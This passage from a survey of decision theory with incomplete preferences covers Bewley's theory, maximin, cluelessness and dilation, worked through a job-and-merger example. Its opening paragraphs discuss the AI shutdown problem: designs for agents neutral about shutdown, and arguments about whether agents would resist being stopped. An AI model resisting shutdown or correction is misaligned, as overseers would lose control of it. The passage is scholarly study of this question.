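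*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown differently, as a game in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences. The person tells the machine her preferences and whether to shut down. Her preferences about its tasks and about shutdown must be independent of each other.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that Thornley's approach makes agents much less useful. Suppose an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button. An agent trained to be neutral presses the button half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring, so it can fall arbitrarily far behind an ordinary agent. Cullen and colleagues had measured usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collects, given the run length it chose. They grant that total coins would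 be closer to the usual meaning of "usefulness", but an agent that maximized the total would prefer longer runs, which they want to prevent.

This loss differs from the loss in a money pump. The woman who ends up with A is worse off by her own standards, whereas the neutral agent has no preference for the longer run and falls short only by its designers' standards. Thorstad doubts that the designers need to accept this loss. He argues that the case for expecting agents to resist shutdown when their actions would cause a catastrophe depends on assumptions that nobody has adequately defended. One of these is that the agents would care little about what people want, even after an urgent request to stop.

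## Choosing when probabilities are missing too

Every gamble the woman has considered so far had known probabilities. Suppose instead that a company offers her job A if its merger goes through and job B if it doesn't. She knows what both jobs involve, but she can't settle on a probability for the merger. This is deep uncertainty, and it can leave her without a preference even when she is sure how the jobs compare.

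### Unsettled values and unsettled beliefs

Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, distinguish indecisiveness in tastes from indecisiveness in beliefs. If the woman can't rank job A against her present job, the gap in her preferences must come from her tastes, since neither job involves any chance. If she can't rank two bets on the same prize, the gap must come from her beliefs, since she would rather win the prize than not. Other gaps could come from either. But if she can rank all sure outcomes and all gambles with known chances, any remaining gap must come from her beliefs.

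A set of probabilities can represent unsettled beliefs in the same way that a set of utility functions represents unsettled values. If the merger has probability p, the company's offer has an expected score of 12p − 2 on u1 and 10 − 12p on u2:

| Probability of the merger | Expected u1 | Expected u2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 8.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | −0.8 |

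Her present job scores 0 on both functions. If she is sure that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the offer scores at least 1.6 on every combination of probability and utility function, so the unanimity rule makes her prefer it. If p could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, some combinations favour the offer and others favour staying, so the rule gives her no preference between them. This gap appears whenever her range extends below 1/6 or above 5/6.

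Unsettled beliefs alone can produce a gap here, as can unsettled values alone, but neither always does. If u1 has weight w and u2 has weight 1 − w, the offer's expected score is 4 + 24(p − ½)(w − ½). At even odds, the score is 4 whatever her rate of exchange between pay and free time. It is also 4 if the weights are equal, whatever the odds. The score falls below zero only when one job is very likely and she cares much more about what the other job provides. If she could narrow the value of a unit of pay from between 1/3 and 3 units of free time to between 3/7 and 7/3, she would prefer the offer even with p anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

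### Bewley's theory and the status quo

The best-known theory of gaps in belief comes from Bewley's 1986 paper *Knightian Decision Theory*. The name refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Knight thought entrepreneurs earn their profits by making investments whose outcomes are uncertain in this sense.

Bewley dropped completeness but kept a single utility function. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, state a version of his rule for a set Π of probability distributions over the possible states:

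x ≽ y if and only if Σ π(s)u(x(s)) ≥ Σ π(s)u(y(s)) for every π in Π,

where x(s) is what option x yields in state s. This is the unanimity rule with probabilities in place of utility functions. If Π contains only one distribution, the rule becomes ordinary expected utility. The larger Π is, the more uncertainty the chooser perceives and the more pairs she leaves unranked.

Bewley added an assumption of inertia, under which people leave the status quo only for something they prefer to it. Suppose the woman has settled on u1, so that a unit of pay is worth three units of free time, but still thinks p could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The company's offer then scores between −0.8 and 8.8. She doesn't prefer it to her present job, so she stays. If she had already signed the company's contract and could still cancel it, the same assumption implies that she would keep it.

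The same preferences therefore lead to opposite choices, depending on where she starts. This has some appeal as a description of behaviour, since people often stick with what they have when the odds are unclear, but it needs a defence as advice. The central problem in *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the published version of Bewley's paper, is how to make inertia precise and show that it is rational. One motive for inertia, according to *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, is to prevent people with gaps in their preferences from making a series of inconsistent decisions.

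*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) presents a more cautious rule, under which someone gives up what she has only if the worst expected value of the new option exceeds the best expected value of the old one. Suppose the woman holds the contract for A or B, judges by u1, and thinks that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The company then offers to improve the contract to A+ if the merger goes through and B+ if it doesn't. The old contract's expected value is between 1.6 and 6.4, and the new one's is between 2.6 and 7.4. Under Bewley's rule she should accept, because the new contract is better by one at every probability. Under the twofold rule she should refuse, because 2.6 is less than 6.4. The twofold rule describes the choices of someone who can't work out what each contract would bring in each state, but it is poor advice for anyone who can.

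One could also require an option to be at least as good as another under some probability, rather than under every one. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) calls the result a justifiable preference and notes that it is complete but not transitive. On u1, with p ranging from 0.05 to 0.95, the woman would count her present job as exactly as good as each contract, yet prefer the new contract to the old.

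A range of probabilities can also protect buyers. In the standard theory of contracts, a seller who knows how buyers' beliefs vary with the value they place on a good can usually design side bets that capture the buyers' whole gain from trade. Lopomo and colleagues show that these bets still work if each buyer's range of probabilities is narrow enough, but fail if the ranges are wide. When the ranges overlap enough, the seller may be able to offer only a single contract.

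### Three rules for the same choice

The three main rules for choosing with a set of probabilities are maximality, E-admissibility and maximin. Under maximin, the chooser takes the option whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. To see how the rules differ, suppose the woman judges by u1 alone and a rival company makes the opposite offer, job B if the merger goes through and job A if it doesn't.

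| Probability of the merger | First offer | Rival offer | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

If p could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, no option beats another at every probability, so all three are maximal. Staying is not E-admissible, because it beats the first offer only if p is below 1/6 and the rival offer only if p is above 5/6, so it is never the best of the three. Yet staying is the maximin choice, since its expected value is always 0, while each offer's could be as low as −0.8. If she can narrow the range to between 0.3 and 0.7, each offer has an expected value of at least 1.6, and all three rules exclude staying.

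She could also toss a coin to decide which offer to accept. She would then have an even chance of A or B whether or not the merger goes through, so the toss scores 4 whatever the probability of the merger. With the toss available, staying is no longer maximal either. Maximin ranks the two offers equally but ranks the toss above both, which violates independence.

In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) defend that violation of independence. They argue that someone with no information about two states might treat bets on them as equivalent, yet reasonably prefer a mixture that removes the uncertainty to either bet. They keep independence only for mixtures with options whose outcomes don't depend on the state.

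"Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model" explains how one person might use both Bewley's rule and maximin. A choice is objectively rational if she can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince her that it is wrong. Her objective ranking of options may be incomplete, but her subjective ranking must be complete because she has to act. Two axioms connect the rankings. Under Consistency, any objectively rational choice is also subjectively rational. Under Caution, she takes an option whose outcome doesn't depend on the state unless she can show that the uncertain option is at least as good. Together with more familiar axioms, these imply that both rankings use the same set of probability distributions. The objective ranking puts one option above another only if every distribution in the set supports it, while the subjective ranking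 compares options by their lowest expected utility across the set.

The result depends mainly on Caution, which is a strong assumption. It requires the woman to turn down an offer that scores between −0.8 and 8.8 in favour of a certain 0. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that many people find this extreme. Without Caution, she might apply maximin to a smaller set of probabilities. If she also accepts independence in full, that set shrinks to a single probability.

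As in the choice between A and B, E-admissibility allows the woman to stay if she has only one of the two offers, but not if she has both. Nehring (2009) argues in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that this dependence on context is legitimate. He thinks a rational chooser looks for options that do well across the probabilities she can't rule out, and that her choices needn't satisfy the usual consistency conditions. On his view, aversion to unknown odds appears only when we force her choices to be consistent, and this aversion is at best "semi-rational".

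Maximin is harder to apply if her values are unsettled too. Gilboa and colleagues assume that she can rank all sure outcomes and all gambles with known chances. If she evaluates options with both u1 and u2, the lowest score depends on how the two scales compare. Multiplying u1 by a hundred changes nothing under the unanimity rule but can change which option maximin selects.

### Sets of probability–utility pairs

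Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, describes two ways to represent someone whose beliefs and values are both unsettled. One pairs every probability distribution in one set with every utility function in another, as the table for the merger did. The other uses only particular pairs, so a given probability distribution may go only with a given utility function.

The choice between them can change the verdict. Suppose the woman relies on two advisers. One gives the merger a 90% chance and judges by u1, while the other gives it a 10% chance and judges by u2. Both value the company's offer at 8.8, so if she uses only the advisers' own pairs of probability and values, she must prefer the offer to her present job. If she also combines the first adviser's probability with the second's values, the offer scores −0.8 and she has a gap.

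The advisers agree about the offer for incompatible reasons. One expects job A and wants it, and the other expects job B and wants that. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity". It is a weaker reason to accept an offer than agreement among advisers who share the same beliefs. A woman who finds each adviser partly right would do better to also consider pairing each adviser's beliefs with the other's preferences.

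If she splits the difference, with a probability of one half and equal weights on u1 and u2, she can reverse a preference that both advisers share. Under this compromise, the company's offer is worth only 4, while a sure job with 1.25 more units of both pay and free time is worth 5, its score on both functions. Yet both advisers prefer the offer to this job, by 8.8 to 5. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that when two people differ in both beliefs and values but agree on the order of at least one pair of prizes, the only probability–utility pairs that preserve every strict preference they share are their own two.

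Averaging the advisers' expected utilities does respect those preferences, but the result no longer combines a probability with a single utility function. Weighting the advisers equally gives the merger a probability of one half. If it goes through, 90% of the weight falls on u1, and if it doesn't, 90% falls on u2. The average therefore represents someone who cares more about pay after a merger and more about free time without one. Such a utility function is called state-dependent because the value of an outcome depends on the state in which it occurs.

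State-dependent utility is not irrational in itself. A merger, for example, might raise local rents and make pay matter more. But state-dependent utility makes beliefs hard to identify from choices. Someone who prefers to receive her bonus if the merger goes through might think a merger likely, or might need the money more in that case. The standard theory avoids the problem with an axiom of state-independence: if a chooser prefers one lottery to another given some event that she considers possible, she must also prefer it given any other event. If her preferences are complete, this axiom and the theory's other axioms yield one probability function and one utility function. Even then, as Nau notes, her choices cannot show that her utilities are the same in every state.

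Without completeness, the state-independence axiom is much weaker, because it can carry a preference from one event to another only if the chooser has that preference. Nau proves that the usual axioms guarantee only that at least one pair of a probability function and a state-independent utility function fits the chooser's preferences. The other utility functions needed to represent those preferences may be state-dependent.

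In Nau's example, the best prize has utility 1, the worst has utility 0, and a middle prize has an unsettled utility u. A gamble X gives the worst prize in state 1, the middle one in state 2 and the best in state 3. The chooser thinks that each state has a probability of at least 0.1 and that X is worth at least 0.5. Her other preferences imply that the value of X exceeds 0.5 by at least the probability of state 1 times (0.9 − u), and by at least the probability of state 2 times (u − 0.1). At least one of these amounts is positive whatever u is, so X must be worth more than 0.5. Nau calculates that it must be worth at least about 0.564.

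That reasoning requires u to be the same in both states. If the middle prize could be worth 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2, both amounts would be zero and X might be worth only 0.5. The ordinary axiom doesn't exclude this, so a chooser offered a sure utility of 0.54 in place of X would have a gap, even though every probability–utility pair that fits her preferences favours X.

Nau closes the loophole with a stronger axiom, which also applies when a preference given some event appears only as part of a larger mixture. In the example, applying the axiom once raises the guaranteed value of X from 0.5 to 0.54, and applying it repeatedly brings the value closer to 0.564. He also discusses a shortcut suggested by Seidenfeld, under which the chooser must prefer X if the axioms rule out a preference for the sure 0.54. Nau objects that this reintroduces completeness. A person who allows gaps in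 their preferences can accept that one preference is impossible without adopting the opposite one.

Seidenfeld and colleagues, who start from strict preferences, face a further difficulty. When only two probability–utility pairs fit a person's preferences, further strict preferences can exclude both without making her inconsistent, so that no pair is left. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore settle for "almost state-independent" utilities, which vary between states by as little as one likes.

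Galaabaatar and Karni's *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (2013) gives two axiom systems that allow both beliefs and values to be unsettled. Their working paper, *Objective and Subjective Expected Utility with Incomplete Preferences*, derives as special cases both Bewley's theory and the theory with many utility functions and one probability.

### Ranking more options with partial information

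So far the sets of utility functions and probabilities have been given. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, start instead from the comparisons a chooser can make. She may rank some outcomes without saying how much better one is than another, and she may compare some exchanges, for example by judging that going from c to a would be a bigger improvement than going from d to b. They call the two rankings together a preference system. Every utility function that fits both rankings is admissible.

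Comparing the differences between outcomes can settle a choice that ranking the outcomes leaves open. Suppose a is better than b, b than c, and c than d. Option X yields d in state 1 and a in state 2, while option Y yields b in state 1 and c in state 2. The chooser knows only that state 1 is no more likely than state 2. Compared with Y, X gains the difference between a and c in state 2 and loses the difference between b and d in state 1. If the gain is larger than the loss, X is better on every admissible combination. If she compared only the worst possible outcome of each option, she would choose Y, because c is better than d, and would ignore everything she knows about the probabilities.

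With more outcomes a computer can do the comparison by linear programming, a standard method for finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints:

1. Treat the utility of each outcome as an unknown number between 0 and 1.
2. Write each ranking of outcomes as an inequality between two utilities, and each ranking of exchanges as an inequality between two differences.
3. Find the lowest possible advantage of X over Y in expected utility, once for each extreme point of the set of probabilities.
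4. If this lowest advantage is never negative, X is at least as good as Y.

The extreme points are enough because expected utility changes linearly between them. If the chooser can only rank five scenarios from most to least likely, there are five extreme points. In the first, the most likely scenario is certain. In the second, the top two scenarios are equally likely, and so on until all five are equally likely.

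Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2022), in *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty*, apply the method to a made-up comparison of six algorithms in five scenarios ordered by probability. They score running time and performance on numerical scales, but treat the scores for how easy each algorithm is to explain only as a ranking. Simple dominance rejects an algorithm only if another does at least as well on every measure in every scenario and better somewhere. It rejects none of the six. The sixth remains because it is the fastest in the least likely scenario, although in the most likely one it is the slowest and does badly on the other two measures.

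| Rule | Algorithms it leaves |
|---|---|
| Simple dominance | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| New rule, no threshold | 1, 2, 4 |
| New rule, half the highest possible threshold | 1, 4 |
| New rule, highest possible threshold | 1 |

The first reduction, from six to three, uses only information the chooser has supplied. The later reductions also depend on a threshold, the smallest difference in utility that a strict preference may represent. Raising the threshold excludes utility functions in which some strict preferences correspond to very small differences. This may be reasonable if she can't notice such differences, but otherwise the further reductions depend on an assumption she hasn't made. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) points out that the rule essentially reduces to stochastic dominance if the threshold is zero, the probabilities are known and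 she can't compare any exchanges.

The method doesn't always narrow the choice. In an example from the 2018 paper, a job-seeker compares three offers in four economic scenarios, ranked from most to least likely. The first offer pays 5,000 a month with all five benefits she cares about in the most likely scenario, but 1,000 with no benefits in the least likely. It is better than each rival in the first three scenarios and worse in the last. If all four scenarios are equally likely and she cares enough about avoiding the 1,000 with no benefits, it is worse overall than either rival, so the unanimity rule can't rank any two of the offers. But only the first offer passes a weaker test, which requires an offer to be best at every admissible probability on at least one admissible utility function.

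### The objection that these rules permit too much

The unanimity rule gives less guidance as the set of probabilities widens. Jansen and colleagues show that if the set contains every possible probability and the chooser can't compare any exchanges, their rule rejects only the options that simple dominance rejects. Philosophers have objected most strongly to this lack of guidance in the debate about the long-run effects of our actions.

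Hilary Greaves distinguished two cases of uncertainty about long-term effects in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping someone across the road may delay a few people and so change which children they later conceive, with enormous consequences over the centuries. But there is no more reason to expect good consequences from helping than from not helping, so these possibilities seem to cancel out. Donating to prevent malaria saves children, which may affect population growth, economic development and politics, but here there are specific arguments that the effects will be good and others that they will be bad. Greaves called this second case complex cluelessness, and a set of probabilities is a natural way to represent it.

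Suppose a donation does 1 unit of good soon, and its long-run effects have an expected value between −50 and 50, depending on which probabilities the donor uses. Compared with keeping the money, the donation's total expected value lies between −49 and 51, so the donor can't rank the two options. If the donation did ten times as much good soon, the range would be −40 to 60, which would hardly help the donor choose.

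In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen compared a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Under maximality, a donor with a wide enough set of probabilities may give to either, even if her only aim is to do the most good. Mogensen concluded that we have no compelling decision theory that takes the distant future into account, reflects how uncertain we are, and supports the usual rankings of charities.

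Replacing maximality with E-admissibility doesn't help, because the two rules agree when there are only two options, apart from ties. Inertia and maximin give answers, but questionable ones. Inertia favours whatever the donor was already doing, for reasons unrelated to doing good. Maximin's answer depends on which option she counts as safe, and keeping the money has unknown long-run effects too.

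The donor could assign a single probability to every effect. Her expected values would then rank the two charities, but the ranking might depend on a number she could easily have set slightly higher or lower. This is an improvement only if her evidence supports that number, since otherwise the complete ranking just hides her uncertainty.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose another answer in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, which is to set aside the effects the donor is clueless about and choose by the rest. In the example, she would disregard the long-run effects and donate, because the near-term benefit is positive. This fits how most people think about charity and doesn't require her to invent a probability.

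Bracketing can give different answers depending on how she divides up the effects. Suppose the near-term benefit is 1 and the effect on future people lies between −10 and 8. If she treats future people as one group, she sets that effect aside and donates. But suppose the effect consists of a definite loss of 3 for one group and an effect between −7 and 11 for another. She is then clueless only about the second group, and setting it aside leaves a total of 1 − 3 = −2, so she should keep the money. Anyone who brackets therefore needs a reason to prefer one division over another. Bracketing also raises a question about motive, because a donor who cares about everyone equally still cares about the people she sets aside.

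Defenders of the unanimity rule can reply that it is sometimes right to permit either choice. If the evidence doesn't show which charity does more good, a rule that picked one would require knowledge nobody has. The rule still forbids some choices. Suppose two organisations would run the same programme, but one could protect more children for the same money, and any other difference the donor can foresee also favours it. The long-run effects the programmes share then cancel out, and she must prefer that organisation. But this reply can't give most donors what they want, which is a ranking of programmes that differ in kind.

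Much therefore depends on how wide the set of probabilities should be. In *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, Bewley (2011) derives the set from a standardized degree of aversion to uncertainty in a common statistical model, so that it doesn't have to be chosen case by case. No comparable method exists for effects centuries away. If a donor admits every probability she can't conclusively refute, almost no choice is forbidden.

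### When information closes a gap

Evidence about the merger can give the woman a preference between the company's offer and her present job. She doesn't need an exact probability, because learning that p lies between 1/6 and 5/6 is enough. But even an exact probability may not settle her choice. If she learns that p is exactly 0.1, the offer still scores −0.8 on u1 and 8.8 on u2, and she would need a narrower range of exchange rates to have a preference.

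New information can also leave her unable to rank options she could rank before. If she knows that the merger has an even chance of going through, she prefers the offer to her present job. Once she hears that it has gone through, the offer is job A, which she can't rank against her present job.

More surprisingly, this can happen through beliefs alone. Suppose a fair coin, instead of the merger, decides between A and B, with A on heads. She prefers this gamble to staying. Before she sees the coin, someone tells her that it landed heads if the merger went through and tails if it didn't. The chance of heads is now the chance of the merger, which could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, so she no longer prefers the gamble. The same would happen if she heard that the coin and the merger had not matched, since the chance of heads would then be 1 − p. She knew in advance that she would lose her preference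 whichever answer she heard. Statisticians call this dilation. It is awkward for anyone who thinks she should always defer to a better-informed self, because that self is less able to choose.

The remedy for a gap in values depends on its source. Jansen and colleagues distinguish a company that has too little data on its customers' preferences from a customer whose own preferences are incomplete. More observations can fill the company's gaps, but they can't reveal a ranking that the customer doesn't have. If a customer can't rank two outcomes because one is unfamiliar, trying it may give her a preference, as it might for the diner who had tasted neither dish. But the woman already knows what her present job and job A are like, and she can't learn how much free time a unit of pay is worth from any fact about the merger.
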